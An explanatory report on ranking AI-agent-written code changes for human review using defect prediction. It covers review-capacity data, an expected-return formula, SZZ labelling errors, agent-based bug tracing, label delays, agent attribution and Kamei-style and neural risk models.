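# Using defect prediction to decide which AI-written code humans should review

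## The review shortage and the idea of predicting defects

Defect prediction is a branch of software engineering research on estimating which code is likely to contain faults before anyone has found them. Testers and reviewers do not have time to check everything with equal care, so they can use these estimates to decide where to look first. The field is several decades old, but AI coding agents have given it a new use. These programs take a task in plain language, then write, run and revise code on their own. They now produce code faster than people can read it, so someone has to choose which code a person will read.

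### Changes, reviews and defects

Developers mostly edit an existing codebase a piece at a time, and a version-control system such as Git records each edit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual routine. A developer records related edits together as a commit, with a brief description, and the team can reverse the commit later. After finishing a task, the developer submits a pull request to signal that the code is ready for inspection. Colleagues read the code, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the main version of the program. Meta calls the submitted unit a "diff" and merging "landing". This report uses *change* for all of these, meaning one piece of submitted code that someone can accept, send back or reject.

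In a code review, someone reads a change after it is submitted and before it is merged. Reviewers look for defects, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists spreading knowledge and sharing ownership of the code among the goals. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which had assigned roles and a formal meeting. Fagan reported that these inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Later research by Votta found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone, which made the meeting hard to justify. Review moved to mailing lists and then, after GitHub launched in 2008, to pull requests, but a person still had to read the code.

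A defect is a fault that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. Defects range from a crooked label to a payment system that charges customers twice. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who reads a defective change notices the fault. A fault that reaches the merged code is an escaped defect. One developer told Newman and colleagues about such a case, in which an AI-written fix solved the original problem but would nearly always have broken the way people view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

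### Why review became the scarce step

For a long time, code review kept pace with code writing without anyone planning for it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says this worked because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct figures. It reports that in one year the significant lines of code in each human-landed change rose by 105.9%, while the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. It attributes over 80% of the growth in changes to agents. If both increases applied to the same set of changes, each developer would be submitting about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). This is a rough estimate because the 105.9% figure covers only changes that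 humans landed.

Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting for review. Adams and colleagues don't report how large the fall was. They also have a reason to emphasize the backlog, since their paper presents a system that lets low-risk changes land without human review. But data from outside Meta show a similar trend.

*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. That is a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Many commits belong to personal projects that nobody reviews, so the count overstates the load on reviewers. Two groups of economists have studied what happens to the extra code.

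Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Those who adopted agents that work alongside the developer wrote 741% more lines of code and submitted 65% more pull requests, but their software releases rose by only 20%. In the economists' model, each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, far below 1, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for human effort. If human effort at a stage stays fixed, the model implies that output can rise by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), however much the incoming code grows, where θ is the percentage gain in output from the first one percent of extra code. With θ at 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by 26%.

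Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and observed the review stage directly. After a firm adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. The paper was updated in November 2026 with data from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports from the update that pull requests rose by 35.7%, time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and labour spent on review by an estimated 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell. Completed tasks now showed a borderline rise of 13.7%. The shortage at these firms showed up as waiting time and diverted labour. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so they give no sign that reviewers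 had stopped doing their job. Hiring would ease the shortage only slowly, because 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code in question.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, where the median respondent reviews code for six to ten hours a week. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored that survey, so it deserves less weight. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) quotes an interviewed developer who said that manually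 reviewing an AI-written implementation took "three to four times as long" as generating it.

Most developers have already tried the obvious remedy, which is to have AI review code too. The 82% in the Newman survey who had used AI for review had as much difficulty keeping up as the others, if not slightly more. This doesn't show that the tools fail, because overloaded reviewers are probably the first to use them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that if one model writes a change and another approves it, little independent evidence remains that the change is sound. But requiring a human to read every line limits agents' output to human reading speed. The paper recommends more scrutiny for riskier changes.

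*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-authored changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the rate for human-authored changes. But for 40.1% of agent-authored changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-authored changes was 21.5%. Agent-authored changes get more independent review than human-authored ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. Even a team that looks at every change has to divide limited attention among them.

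### From risky files to risky changes

Early defect prediction models used a program's history to estimate which modules or files were prone to faults. A developer might learn, often late in development, that a file of several thousand lines was risky, and would then have to search all of it. *KG-Commit* (2026) traces the alternative, scoring each change separately, to work by Audris Mockus and David Weiss in 2000. (Mockus also co-wrote the Meta paper.) They studied 5ESS, a telephone system, using logistic regression, which turns a set of measurements into a probability. A later study extended the approach to open-source projects, with 78% accuracy and 60% recall according to *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017). Recall is the share of defect-inducing changes that the model flagged, so it missed 40% of them. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds,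 because when most changes are clean, a model can score well by calling nearly everything clean.

A large study by Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues then gave the approach its modern form, called just-in-time defect prediction, in which a model scores each change when it is submitted. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), the measurements in Kamei's model include how many files the change touches, how many lines it adds or deletes, whether it fixes an earlier defect and how experienced its author is. *Predictive Models in Software Engineering* (2020) judges this more useful in practice than scoring whole files. The author still remembers the code at that point, and a single change is small enough for a reviewer to read. Review is one of several uses for these scores. *Raise or Check?* uses the risk of a change to decide how much extra fuzzing it should get, meaning how long to run the program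 on generated inputs to try to make it fail.

A defect predictor estimates how likely a change is to be defective, whereas a tool that finds defects identifies a specific line and the problem with it. If the tool reports that a function divides by a number that can be zero, a developer can check whether that is true. A predictor might give a change a 20% risk because it is large, touches many files and comes from a newcomer, even though every line might be correct. No single case can prove that score wrong, but it is a good estimate if about twenty of every hundred changes with the same score turn out to be defective.

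Meta uses both kinds of tool. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, while a separate language model checks the code for specific problems such as logic errors or security holes. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because some newer predictors also learn from the text of the code, but those predictors still produce a score, and someone still has to find the fault.

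### What an hour of review is worth

Suppose a team has a fixed number of review hours for the week, its review budget, and more changes than it can read. The return on reviewing a given change is

**(probability of a defect × catch rate × loss if the defect escapes) ÷ review cost**

The three terms in the numerator are multiplied because a review prevents a loss only if the change contains a defect and the reviewer notices it. The team calculates the ratio for every change and reviews the changes from highest to lowest until the budget runs out. When each change takes little time to review compared with the budget, this selection is very close to the best possible, because the only time wasted is what remains at the end when there is too little for the next change.

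In a hypothetical example, one change alters 40 lines of billing code and another reorganises 600 lines of tests, which are code used only to check other code. Losses and effort are both measured in hours of staff time.

| | Billing change | Test refactor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 lines | 600 lines |
| Probability of a defect | 5% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 50% |
| Loss if the defect escapes | 50 hours | 4 hours |
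| Expected saving from review | 1.5 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Review cost | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Return per hour of review | 3 | 0.1 |

A team that ranked these changes by risk alone would start with the test refactor and spend four hours reviewing it to save, on average, 24 minutes. In the same four hours, the team could review eight changes like the billing one and expect to save 12 hours. The refactor's return is below 1, so reviewing it for defects takes more time than it saves, even if the team has hours to spare.

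The billing change comes out ahead of the refactor by a factor of 30, even though the refactor is four times as likely to be defective. An escaped defect in the billing change would cost 12.5 times as much, reviewing the change takes one-eighth the effort, and the review is 1.2 times as likely to catch a defect. Dividing risk by review effort, which is roughly the idea behind the effort-aware metrics that researchers use to judge predictors, already puts the two changes in the right order, but only by a factor of two. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference in what an escaped defect would cost.

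The formula counts only defects, so a team that also uses review to teach newcomers or keep people familiar with the code will want to read some changes with a poor return. It also treats reviewers as interchangeable, though somebody who knows the billing code will probably read it faster and notice more. The loss term has to allow for later safeguards, since a defect that automated tests would catch an hour after merging does much less harm than one that reaches customers.

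A defect predictor supplies at most the first of the four terms, the probability that a change will cause harm. Meta expresses its score as a percentile, which is enough to sort changes by risk but can't replace a probability that has to be multiplied by a loss. A team can estimate review cost from the size of a change, and the loss from what the code does and who depends on it. The catch rate is harder to estimate because it requires knowing what reviewers miss.

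The less the other terms vary, the more accurate the predictor has to be. In the example, the ratio of the two risk estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to reverse the order, so even a crude score would be enough, and better estimates of the losses would help more than a better predictor. But among fifty changes of similar size to the same billing system, the other terms are nearly equal, so the order depends almost entirely on the risk score.

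## How past changes are labelled as defective

A defect predictor learns from past changes labelled as either defect-inducing or clean. Nobody knows which label is correct when a change is merged, so researchers assign it later, usually by starting from a bug fix and searching backwards for the change that made the fix necessary. The standard algorithm for this is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. As of August 2019, 8 of the 15 public datasets for defect prediction took their labels from SZZ, according to *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022).

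### SZZ on a small example

Suppose an online shop gives a discount on orders of $100 or more, and its records contain three events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Change A adds the line `if total > 100:` to the discount code |
| 2 May | A customer files bug report 212: an order of exactly $100 got no discount |
| 5 May | Change B, "Fix #212", replaces the line with `if total >= 100:` |

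SZZ first looks for bug fixes. It finds the number 212 in B's message, looks up that report and checks whether it matches B. *Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) lists the four checks: someone resolved the report as fixed, the report is assigned to B's author, B's message repeats the report's title or description, and a file that B changes is attached to the report. SZZ accepts the match if at least two checks pass, or if one passes and the message also contains a word like "fix" or clearly refers to a report.

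SZZ then finds the change that last touched the lines B removed or altered. Git's `git blame` command does this lookup, and here it returns change A. Finally, a change merged after 2 May could not have caused a bug reported on 2 May, so SZZ normally ignores it, with exceptions for changes such as failed attempts at the fix. Change A dates from March, so SZZ labels it defect-inducing. Any change that SZZ does not trace a bug to counts as clean.

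This only works if the lines that a fix removes are the lines that caused the bug. Suppose that on 10 April another developer had renamed `total` to `order_total` everywhere, which is a refactoring, an edit that reorganises code without changing what it does. The rename would be the last change to touch the faulty line, so SZZ would wrongly label the rename defective and A clean.

Other fixes only add lines. If the discount code crashes on empty orders, the developer might insert a check for them and remove nothing. SZZ then has no line to trace, so the change that left out the check stays labelled clean. When a commit mixes a fix with other edits, SZZ can label a harmless change defective. If B also deleted an unused import, SZZ would flag the change that added the import. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) illustrate this error with real code in *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting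 Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels*.

Sometimes the cause of a defect is in a different file from the fix. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Linux kernel developer who changed a constant shared by several files. Each file then needed a unit conversion, and the developer missed one. The later fix touched only the missed file, so tracing its lines could not lead back to the constant.

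### How often SZZ is wrong

Herbold and colleagues ran SZZ on 38 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation and compared the results with a cleaned-up set of labels. For every 100 changes that the cleaned labels marked as defect-inducing, SZZ found about 92 and blamed about 93 others. So roughly half of the changes it blamed were wrong. (These are medians across the projects.)

Most of these errors came from the first step. The researchers read 11,295 reports that developers had filed as bugs, and in the median project 42.3% weren't bugs. They were mostly requests for improvements. Matching changes to reports by number adds more mistakes. In one project, a core developer had filed a test report that received the number 1, so SZZ could treat any change by that developer with a 1 in its message as a bug fix. Only about half of the changes that SZZ treated as fixes actually fixed a bug.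 When the researchers gave SZZ a verified list of fixes, the wrongly blamed changes fell from 93 to 12 per 100.

That makes line tracing look better than it is, because the cleaned labels also relied on `git blame`. If tracing led to the wrong change in both versions, the comparison counted it as correct. Developers' messages had named the cause of 20 bugs, and the improved version of SZZ found the right change for 16 of them.

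The Linux kernel provides a more independent test. Since October 2013, its developers have marked bug fixes with the identifier of the change that introduced the bug. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 of these fixes. Because the fixes are already identified, the test covers only how well a method traces each bug to the change that introduced it. They checked 383 of the developers' labels by hand. 81% clearly pointed to the cause, and most of the rest pointed to a partial cause or were too hard for them to judge.

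| Result of the original SZZ | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every defect-inducing change | 57.7% |
| Found some of them | 1.3% |
| Missed: the fix only adds lines | 17.5% |
| Missed: the defect-inducing change only removes lines | 0.5% |
| Missed: the cause is an older edit to the same lines | 4.1% |
| Missed: the cause is elsewhere in the same function or file | 11.8% |
| Missed: the cause is in another file | 7.2% |

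Even when SZZ found the right change, it often flagged others as well. Its precision, the share of flagged changes that had introduced the bug, was 0.42, and its recall was 0.58. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.49. Five later variants had F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.51. The best variant flags only the most recent candidate, which raised precision to 0.59 but cut recall to 0.45.

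Better filtering can't do much about this, because the defect-inducing change is often not among the candidates. *AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,102 fixes from Linux, Apache and other GitHub projects, and found that `git blame` led directly to 57.2% of the defect-inducing changes. Another 10.3% were older than the blamed change, as in the renaming example, and 17.7% were newer, which can happen when someone alters a setting and exposes a fault in code that had worked until then.

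### Tracing with language models

In 2026 researchers made much more progress by letting AI agents search the history. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) give an agent a fix, its message, and the past changes to every file the fix touched. The agent searches these changes for short strings, typically about 21 characters long, rather than reading them all. One Linux fix only added a check involving a certain function, so SZZ had nothing to trace. The agent searched for the function's name and found the change that had introduced it.

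On a sample of 200 Linux fixes, the original SZZ had an F1 score of 0.54, the best method of 2025 had 0.64, and this agent had 0.81. The 2025 method also used a language model, but only to judge candidates that `git blame` had found. Giving it a newer model barely changed its score, so most of the agent's gain seems to come from its freedom to search. Memorised answers don't explain the gain, because the best combination of agent and model scored 0.86 on 100 fixes written after the models' training data ended. The cheapest combination scored 0.79 at four cents per fix, so a company could trace 10,000 fixes for about $400.

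Other agents also improved on the 2025 method, by up to 34% in Shi and colleagues' work and up to 27% in *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a whole repository with no instructions on how to search. In 79 Java cases it scored 0.771, compared with 0.392 for the original SZZ and 0.696 for Risse and Böhme's agent. It rarely used `git blame`. It usually read the messages of past changes first, then opened the changes that looked relevant.

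Claude Code disagreed with the developers' labels in 22 of these cases. Kondo and colleagues concluded that the agent was wrong in six, the label was wrong in seven, and the other nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After they corrected or removed the doubtful labels, the agent's score on the remaining 67 cases rose to 0.938. This figure is probably too high, because they rechecked only the cases where Claude Code had disagreed, so any wrong label it agreed with would have stayed in the data.

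In four of the ambiguous cases, one change had introduced faulty code that did no harm until a later change used it differently. Either change could count as the cause. For deciding what to review, there is good reason to label the later change as defective, since the program worked before it and failed after it. But a predictor trained only on such changes would not learn to recognise the hidden faults that those changes exposed.

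All of these experiments start from fixes that developers had already identified, so they don't show whether an agent can tell real bug fixes from the mislabelled improvements that caused most of the errors in the Apache data.

### Whether wrong labels spoil a predictor

The evidence on whether wrong labels harm defect predictors is mixed. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* describes an experiment in which errors from one SZZ variant significantly reduced a predictor's accuracy, while errors from the original SZZ and another variant made little difference. Herbold and colleagues found no significant harm from wrong labels in the training data. Wrong labels in the test data were more serious, because they distort the measurement of accuracy. If 25 of 100 files are defective but the labels mark 50, a useless model that flags every file will appear to be right half the time instead of a quarter.

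*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* compared labelling methods for security defects, using 28 differently labelled datasets built from about 140,000 changes. The labels depended heavily on the method. When two automatic methods were used to find security fixes in OpenSSL, an encryption library, they agreed on only 16 changes; one found another 113 and the other another 145. Yet predictors trained on SZZ's labels were competitive with those trained on manual labels at ranking changes by risk. A ranking can remain useful despite many random labelling errors, because they blur the difference between risky and safe changes without reversing it. Systematic errors are harder to average out. SZZ misses any bug whose fix only adds lines, so predictors trained on its labels will tend to rate changes that omit a necessary check as safe.

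### Reverts and production incidents

A team can avoid tracing by using records that already identify the defective change. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, and Git's standard revert message identifies the change it undoes. Engineers also often investigate which change triggered a production incident (a failure in a running service). Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts such incidents.

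Reverts identify only a small share of defect-inducing changes. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) report that developers reverted between 0.9% and 1.6% of human-authored commits in three groups of projects. In the Apache projects, the cleaned labels marked a median of 5.2% of changes as defect-inducing. The comparison is rough because the projects differ, but it suggests that reverts would miss more than two-thirds of defect-inducing changes even if every revert removed a defect. Some reverts don't, because teams also revert changes when a launch is postponed or two pieces of work conflict.

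| Label source | Precision | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | 42% on Linux, even with confirmed fixes | Misses fixes that only add lines | Until someone fixes the bug |
| Tracing with an agent | 82% on Linux, with confirmed fixes | Includes many fixes that only add lines | Until someone fixes the bug |
| Reverts | Probably fairly high | Around 1% of changes | Probably short, since later work makes a change harder to undo |
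| Incidents | Probably high if engineers investigate each one | Only serious failures in running systems | Until the failure and its investigation |

The entries for reverts and incidents are judgements based on how teams create these records, not measured error rates. Incidents point to serious defects, so a predictor trained on them partly accounts for how serious a failure would be as well as how likely it is. But incidents are rare. If one change in a thousand causes an incident, a team that merges 5,000 changes a year gets five examples a year to learn from, which is far too few. Incident labels therefore mainly suit very large companies.

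### Why recent changes look clean

These labels always come late, because a defective change looks clean from the day it is merged until someone discovers the defect. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a study by Cabral, Minku and colleagues in which finding the defect took from one day to more than 11 years. The median for a project was typically around 90 days or less.

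Researchers therefore set a waiting time, often 90 days. *IRJIT* (2022) explains that a change becomes a defect-inducing example as soon as someone traces a defect to it during this time. Otherwise, it becomes a clean example when the time is up, and is relabelled as defect-inducing if someone later traces a defect to it. An experiment that skips the wait trains its predictor on labels that nobody would have had at the time, which can give a false picture of how well the predictor performs.

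The delay in finding defects makes new agents look safer than they are. Suppose that 10% of all changes are defective and that half of the remaining hidden defects are found every 90 days. Of the changes merged a year ago, 9.4% would now be labelled defective. But if a team has used a new agent version at a steady rate for 90 days, only 2.8% of that version's changes would be. The new version would appear more than three times as safe as last year's authors despite having the same defect rate, so a fair comparison has to use changes of the same age.

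Waiting longer gives better labels, but by then the agent may be out of date. With a 90-day wait, the first clean examples from a new version arrive three months after its release. Khosravani and Mockus counted 3,543 commits by the agent OpenHands in January 2025 and 607 in October. Google's agent Jules made more than 200,000 commits within nine months of its launch. Even an agent that keeps its name and users may run on a different model by the time the labels are reliable.

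Once a team acts on its risk scores, its reviews can bias later labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that a performance estimate is merely out of date if neither the model nor the true label affects which labels arrive and when, but becomes biased if the model's decisions affect which labels people see. Code review can have this effect. When a reviewer catches a defect before the change is merged, nobody has to fix it later, so SZZ labels the change clean. If the team sends its riskiest changes to the most careful reviewers, the next predictor could learn that such changes are safe. Teams can reduce this bias by also labelling changes as defective when review finds a defect.

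### Knowing who wrote the code

To test whether a predictor works on agent-authored changes, a team also has to know which changes agents wrote. The version-control record often doesn't show this, because an agent may work under the developer's name instead of its own account.

Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: accounts that belong to agents, signatures in commit messages, tags added to a developer's name, and configuration files that tell an agent how to behave in a project. In data up to October 2025, accounts and signatures together identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code. The account search alone found 28,154 (3.3%). A researcher who looked only for agent accounts would have counted the other 822,000 as human work. Any comparison between agents and people, including the paper's own comparison of defect rates, depends on sorting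 commits correctly.

The 3.3% is a share of the commits detected as Claude Code's. This total leaves out commits without any trace of the tool and includes some commits identified by mistake. When the researchers checked samples across several agents by hand, every account match was correct, but signature matches were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 data and 90.5% in the April 2026 data.

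Some agents leave almost no trace in individual commits. GitHub Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects by December 2024, but fewer than 0.5% of commits had a trace of Copilot. A project with the file has probably used Copilot, but the file does not identify which changes Copilot wrote. Many teams also use a "squash merge", which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can drop the agent's name. A separate dataset contains 814,522 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, whereas the search of commits found just 843.

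Khosravani and Mockus recommend a standard field in Git for recording AI involvement. Until one exists, a company that runs its own agents can store the agent's name and version with each change when the agent submits it, and keep that record through the merge. Older changes will still have to be sorted into AI-written and human-written using whatever traces of AI involvement remain.

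## What a risk score is computed from

Most risk scores start from measures that a script can take from the version-control record. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) set the standard list, which describes each change with 14 measures in five groups. The study used more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects.

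| Group | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added | Number of lines the change adds |
| | Lines deleted | Number of lines it removes |
| | File length | Lines in the files before the change |
| Spread | Subsystems, directories, files | How many of each the change touches (three measures) |
| | Entropy | How evenly the edits fall across the files |
| Purpose | Bug fix | Whether the change fixes a defect |
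| File history | Developers | How many people changed these files before |
| | Age | Average time since each file last changed |
| | Previous changes | Number of different changes that last touched these files |
| Author experience | Total | The author's earlier changes |
| | Recent | The same count, with less weight on older changes |
| | Subsystem | The author's earlier changes to the subsystems involved |

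Entropy separates a change concentrated in one file from a change scattered over several. If p_k is the share of the modified lines that lie in file k, then

**H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k**

A change that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3 (1.58), gives 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same 60 lines split 58, 1 and 1, the result is 0.15. Kamei and colleagues expected scattered changes to be riskier because a developer has to keep track of every place that needs editing.

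A change counted as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug" or "fix", or a bug number. Fixes were expected to be risky because files that have had defects tend to have more. A developer's recent experience was the sum of their changes in each year, with each year's count divided by one plus the number of years that had passed. A developer with three changes this year, four last year and three the year before scores 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3 = 6.

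### Turning measures into a probability

Logistic regression multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))**

Training picks the weights that best fit the labels of past changes. Suppose it produced this formula, with weights invented for the example:

**z = −2 + 0.5 × log₂(files) + 0.7 × (1 for a bug fix, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × log₂(days since the files last changed)**

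A bug fix in four files that last changed four days ago has z = −2 + 1 + 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.5, or a defect probability of 38%. A new feature in one file that last changed 64 days ago has z = −2.6, or a probability of 7%. The signs of the weights match what Kamei and colleagues found in open-source projects, where touching more files and fixing a bug were associated with higher risk, and a longer interval since the last change with lower risk. A developer can also use the weights to see why a change scored high. For example, being a bug fix doubles the odds of a defect in this formula.

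The study flagged every change that scored above 0.5. On average, this caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes, and 34% of the flagged changes were defect-inducing. An average open-source project in the study received 9.4 changes a day, 1.9 of them defect-inducing. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, including 1.3 of the defect-inducing ones. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes would read 2.1 clean changes a day and miss 0.6 defect-inducing ones.

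These scores are too high to use as probabilities when estimating expected losses. Defective changes are rare, so the researchers randomly deleted clean changes from the training data until there were equal numbers of both, which inflates every score. A team can correct a score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the project's real ratio of defective to clean changes. Where 20% of changes are defective, the ratio is 1 to 4, so a score of 50% means a 20% risk and a score of 80% means a 50% risk. One of the commercial projects had about 2.5 defective changes for every 100 clean ones, so a score of 50% there would mean a risk of about 2.4%. The correction doesn't change the ranking within a project, but without it a team would greatly overestimate the value of a review.

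### Models that read the code

None of the 14 measures records what the edited code does. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Gerrit, a code review tool. A developer edited one line, replacing the call `db.getAllRefs()` with a variable, `refs`, that did not always hold the complete data. An edit this small looks very safe when judged by size, but it introduced a fault that the team discovered two years later.

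DeepJIT, from 2019, tries to learn which patterns in the text of a change signal a defect. It turns the words of the commit message and the code into lists of numbers, then runs each through a convolutional network, a type of neural network that picks out informative short sequences. A final layer combines the results into a score. CC2Vec, from 2020, adds a second description of the code. It summarizes the added and removed code separately, building up from words to lines to blocks, then compares the two summaries.

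Zeng and colleagues re-examined both models and found a surprise in DeepJIT's published program. It never read the code. It replaced each changed file with the same fixed label, up to ten per change, so its only information about the code was roughly how many files had changed. When the researchers fed it the actual code, as the original paper described, its average AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.744. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective change scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

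One study collected 310,370 changes from six projects and compared neural networks for defect prediction with a logistic regression that used only the number of added lines. *KG-Commit* later ran a similar comparison on 11 Apache projects.

| Model | AUC in Zeng and colleagues | AUC in *KG-Commit* |
|---|---|---|
| Added lines only | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| Kamei's measures, logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.716 |
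| DeepJIT | 0.707 | 0.720 |
| CC2Vec | 0.706 | – |
| Kamei's measures, random forest | – | 0.774 |
| JITLine | – | 0.792 |
| KG-Commit | – | 0.809 |

Kamei's measures include the number of added lines, but logistic regression did worse with all the measures than with added lines alone, probably because the other measures' relationship to defects changes over time. Both versions scored almost the same when Zeng and colleagues tested them on changes from the training period, with 0.721 for all the measures and 0.724 for added lines. On later changes, the full model fell to 0.673, while added lines alone scored 0.725. With a single input, logistic regression simply sorts changes by size, so little can go out of date. But large changes also take longest to review, which makes this ranking less useful to a team short of time.

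The Apache results show that better models can predict defects more accurately from the same measures. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, beat added lines alone when it used 12 of Kamei's measures. It can use combinations of measures, such as a large change to a file that also changed yesterday. JITLine also uses the words in the changed code. The best model, KG-Commit, maintains a graph that links each change to files, code structure and terms in commit messages. It estimates the risk of a new change from the labels of connected past changes.

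This graph could help with faults that lie outside the change. *KG-Commit* gives the example of a developer who moves `Config.java` to another folder without editing its contents. Another file still refers to the old location, so the program no longer compiles. A model given only the change has almost no evidence of the problem. Updating the graph takes about 1.3 seconds per change, which is fast enough for any of the 11 projects.

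Many recent predictors use language models already trained on large collections of code. Researchers fine-tune these models by training them further on labelled changes. JIT-Fine, from 2022, combines one such model, CodeBERT, with Kamei's 14 measures. Monteiro, Cabral and Oliveira (2025) report in *CodeFlowLM* how newer models performed on 27,319 changes from 21 Java projects, of which 8.5% were defect-inducing. The best, UniXcoder, had an AUC of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.52, whereas flagging every change would give an F1 of about 0.16. In their earlier experiments, combining the code and message with Kamei's measures worked best, and small fine-tuned models did much better than GPT and Gemini models that were prompted without fine-tuning.

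*CodeFlowLM* also tests these models on changes in date order, labelling a change clean only after the usual 90-day wait. It keeps fine-tuning the same model as new labels arrive. One of its two versions beat older methods in 16 of 19 projects, measured by the geometric mean of the recalls for defective and clean changes. But in one project its best score was 0.18, compared with 0.48 for the older method. Monteiro and colleagues attribute a similar failure in the same project to a lack of early examples, since only one of the first 300 changes was defective.

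More training data won't necessarily fix a defect predictor's remaining errors. *AI-Driven Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction* (Zhao, 2026) found that performance had stalled mainly on certain types of defect, and that adding examples chosen for those weaknesses helped more than adding data indiscriminately. A predictor with a good average score can therefore still miss most defects of some types.

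### Scoring single lines

Some predictors also rank the lines within a change, which could help a reviewer decide where to start. JITLine uses LIME, which varies the words in a change to estimate how much each contributes to the score. JIT-Fine adds up CodeBERT's attention weights for each line and ranks the lines by the total. These weights are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each part of the text.

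Monteiro and colleagues compared such methods with three general-purpose language models from 2025. They told each model that a change had introduced a bug, and asked it for ten suspicious lines, each with a score.

| Method | Faulty line among the top five | Clean lines ranked above the first faulty line |
|---|---|---|
| JIT-Smart (attention weights) | 69% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 12.3 |
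| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 12.5 |
| JIT-Fine (attention weights) | 51% | 12.2 |

GPT-5 came close to the best specialised method without any training for the task. Many of its false alarms flagged plausible problems, such as a variable that might be empty or a division by a number that might be zero. It saw only the change, so it couldn't check whether code elsewhere ruled these problems out. At least one was a real bug that the dataset had labelled as clean, in which a condition called a method on an object even when the object was missing. GPT-5's true accuracy is therefore probably a little higher than the table shows.

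But the test was also easier than real review. It included only defective changes that another predictor had already flagged, and the models were told in the prompt that there was a bug to find. In practice most changes are clean, and the same prompt would still call for ten suspicious lines in each. These rankings are more useful for guiding a reviewer through a change than for deciding which changes to review.

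### What realistic tests do to the scores

Many published results come from artificially easy test data. According to Kamei and colleagues, the early open-source study that reached 78% accuracy used a balanced sample of defective and clean changes. Real projects have far more clean changes than defective ones, which leads to many false alarms.

Several studies of vulnerability predictors tested them only on changes that introduced or fixed a vulnerability (a defect that attackers can exploit). In *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*, Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) added the ordinary changes back, using more than a million commits from Linux and the video software FFmpeg. This raised the number of safe changes per vulnerable one in the Linux data from 0.88 to 217.

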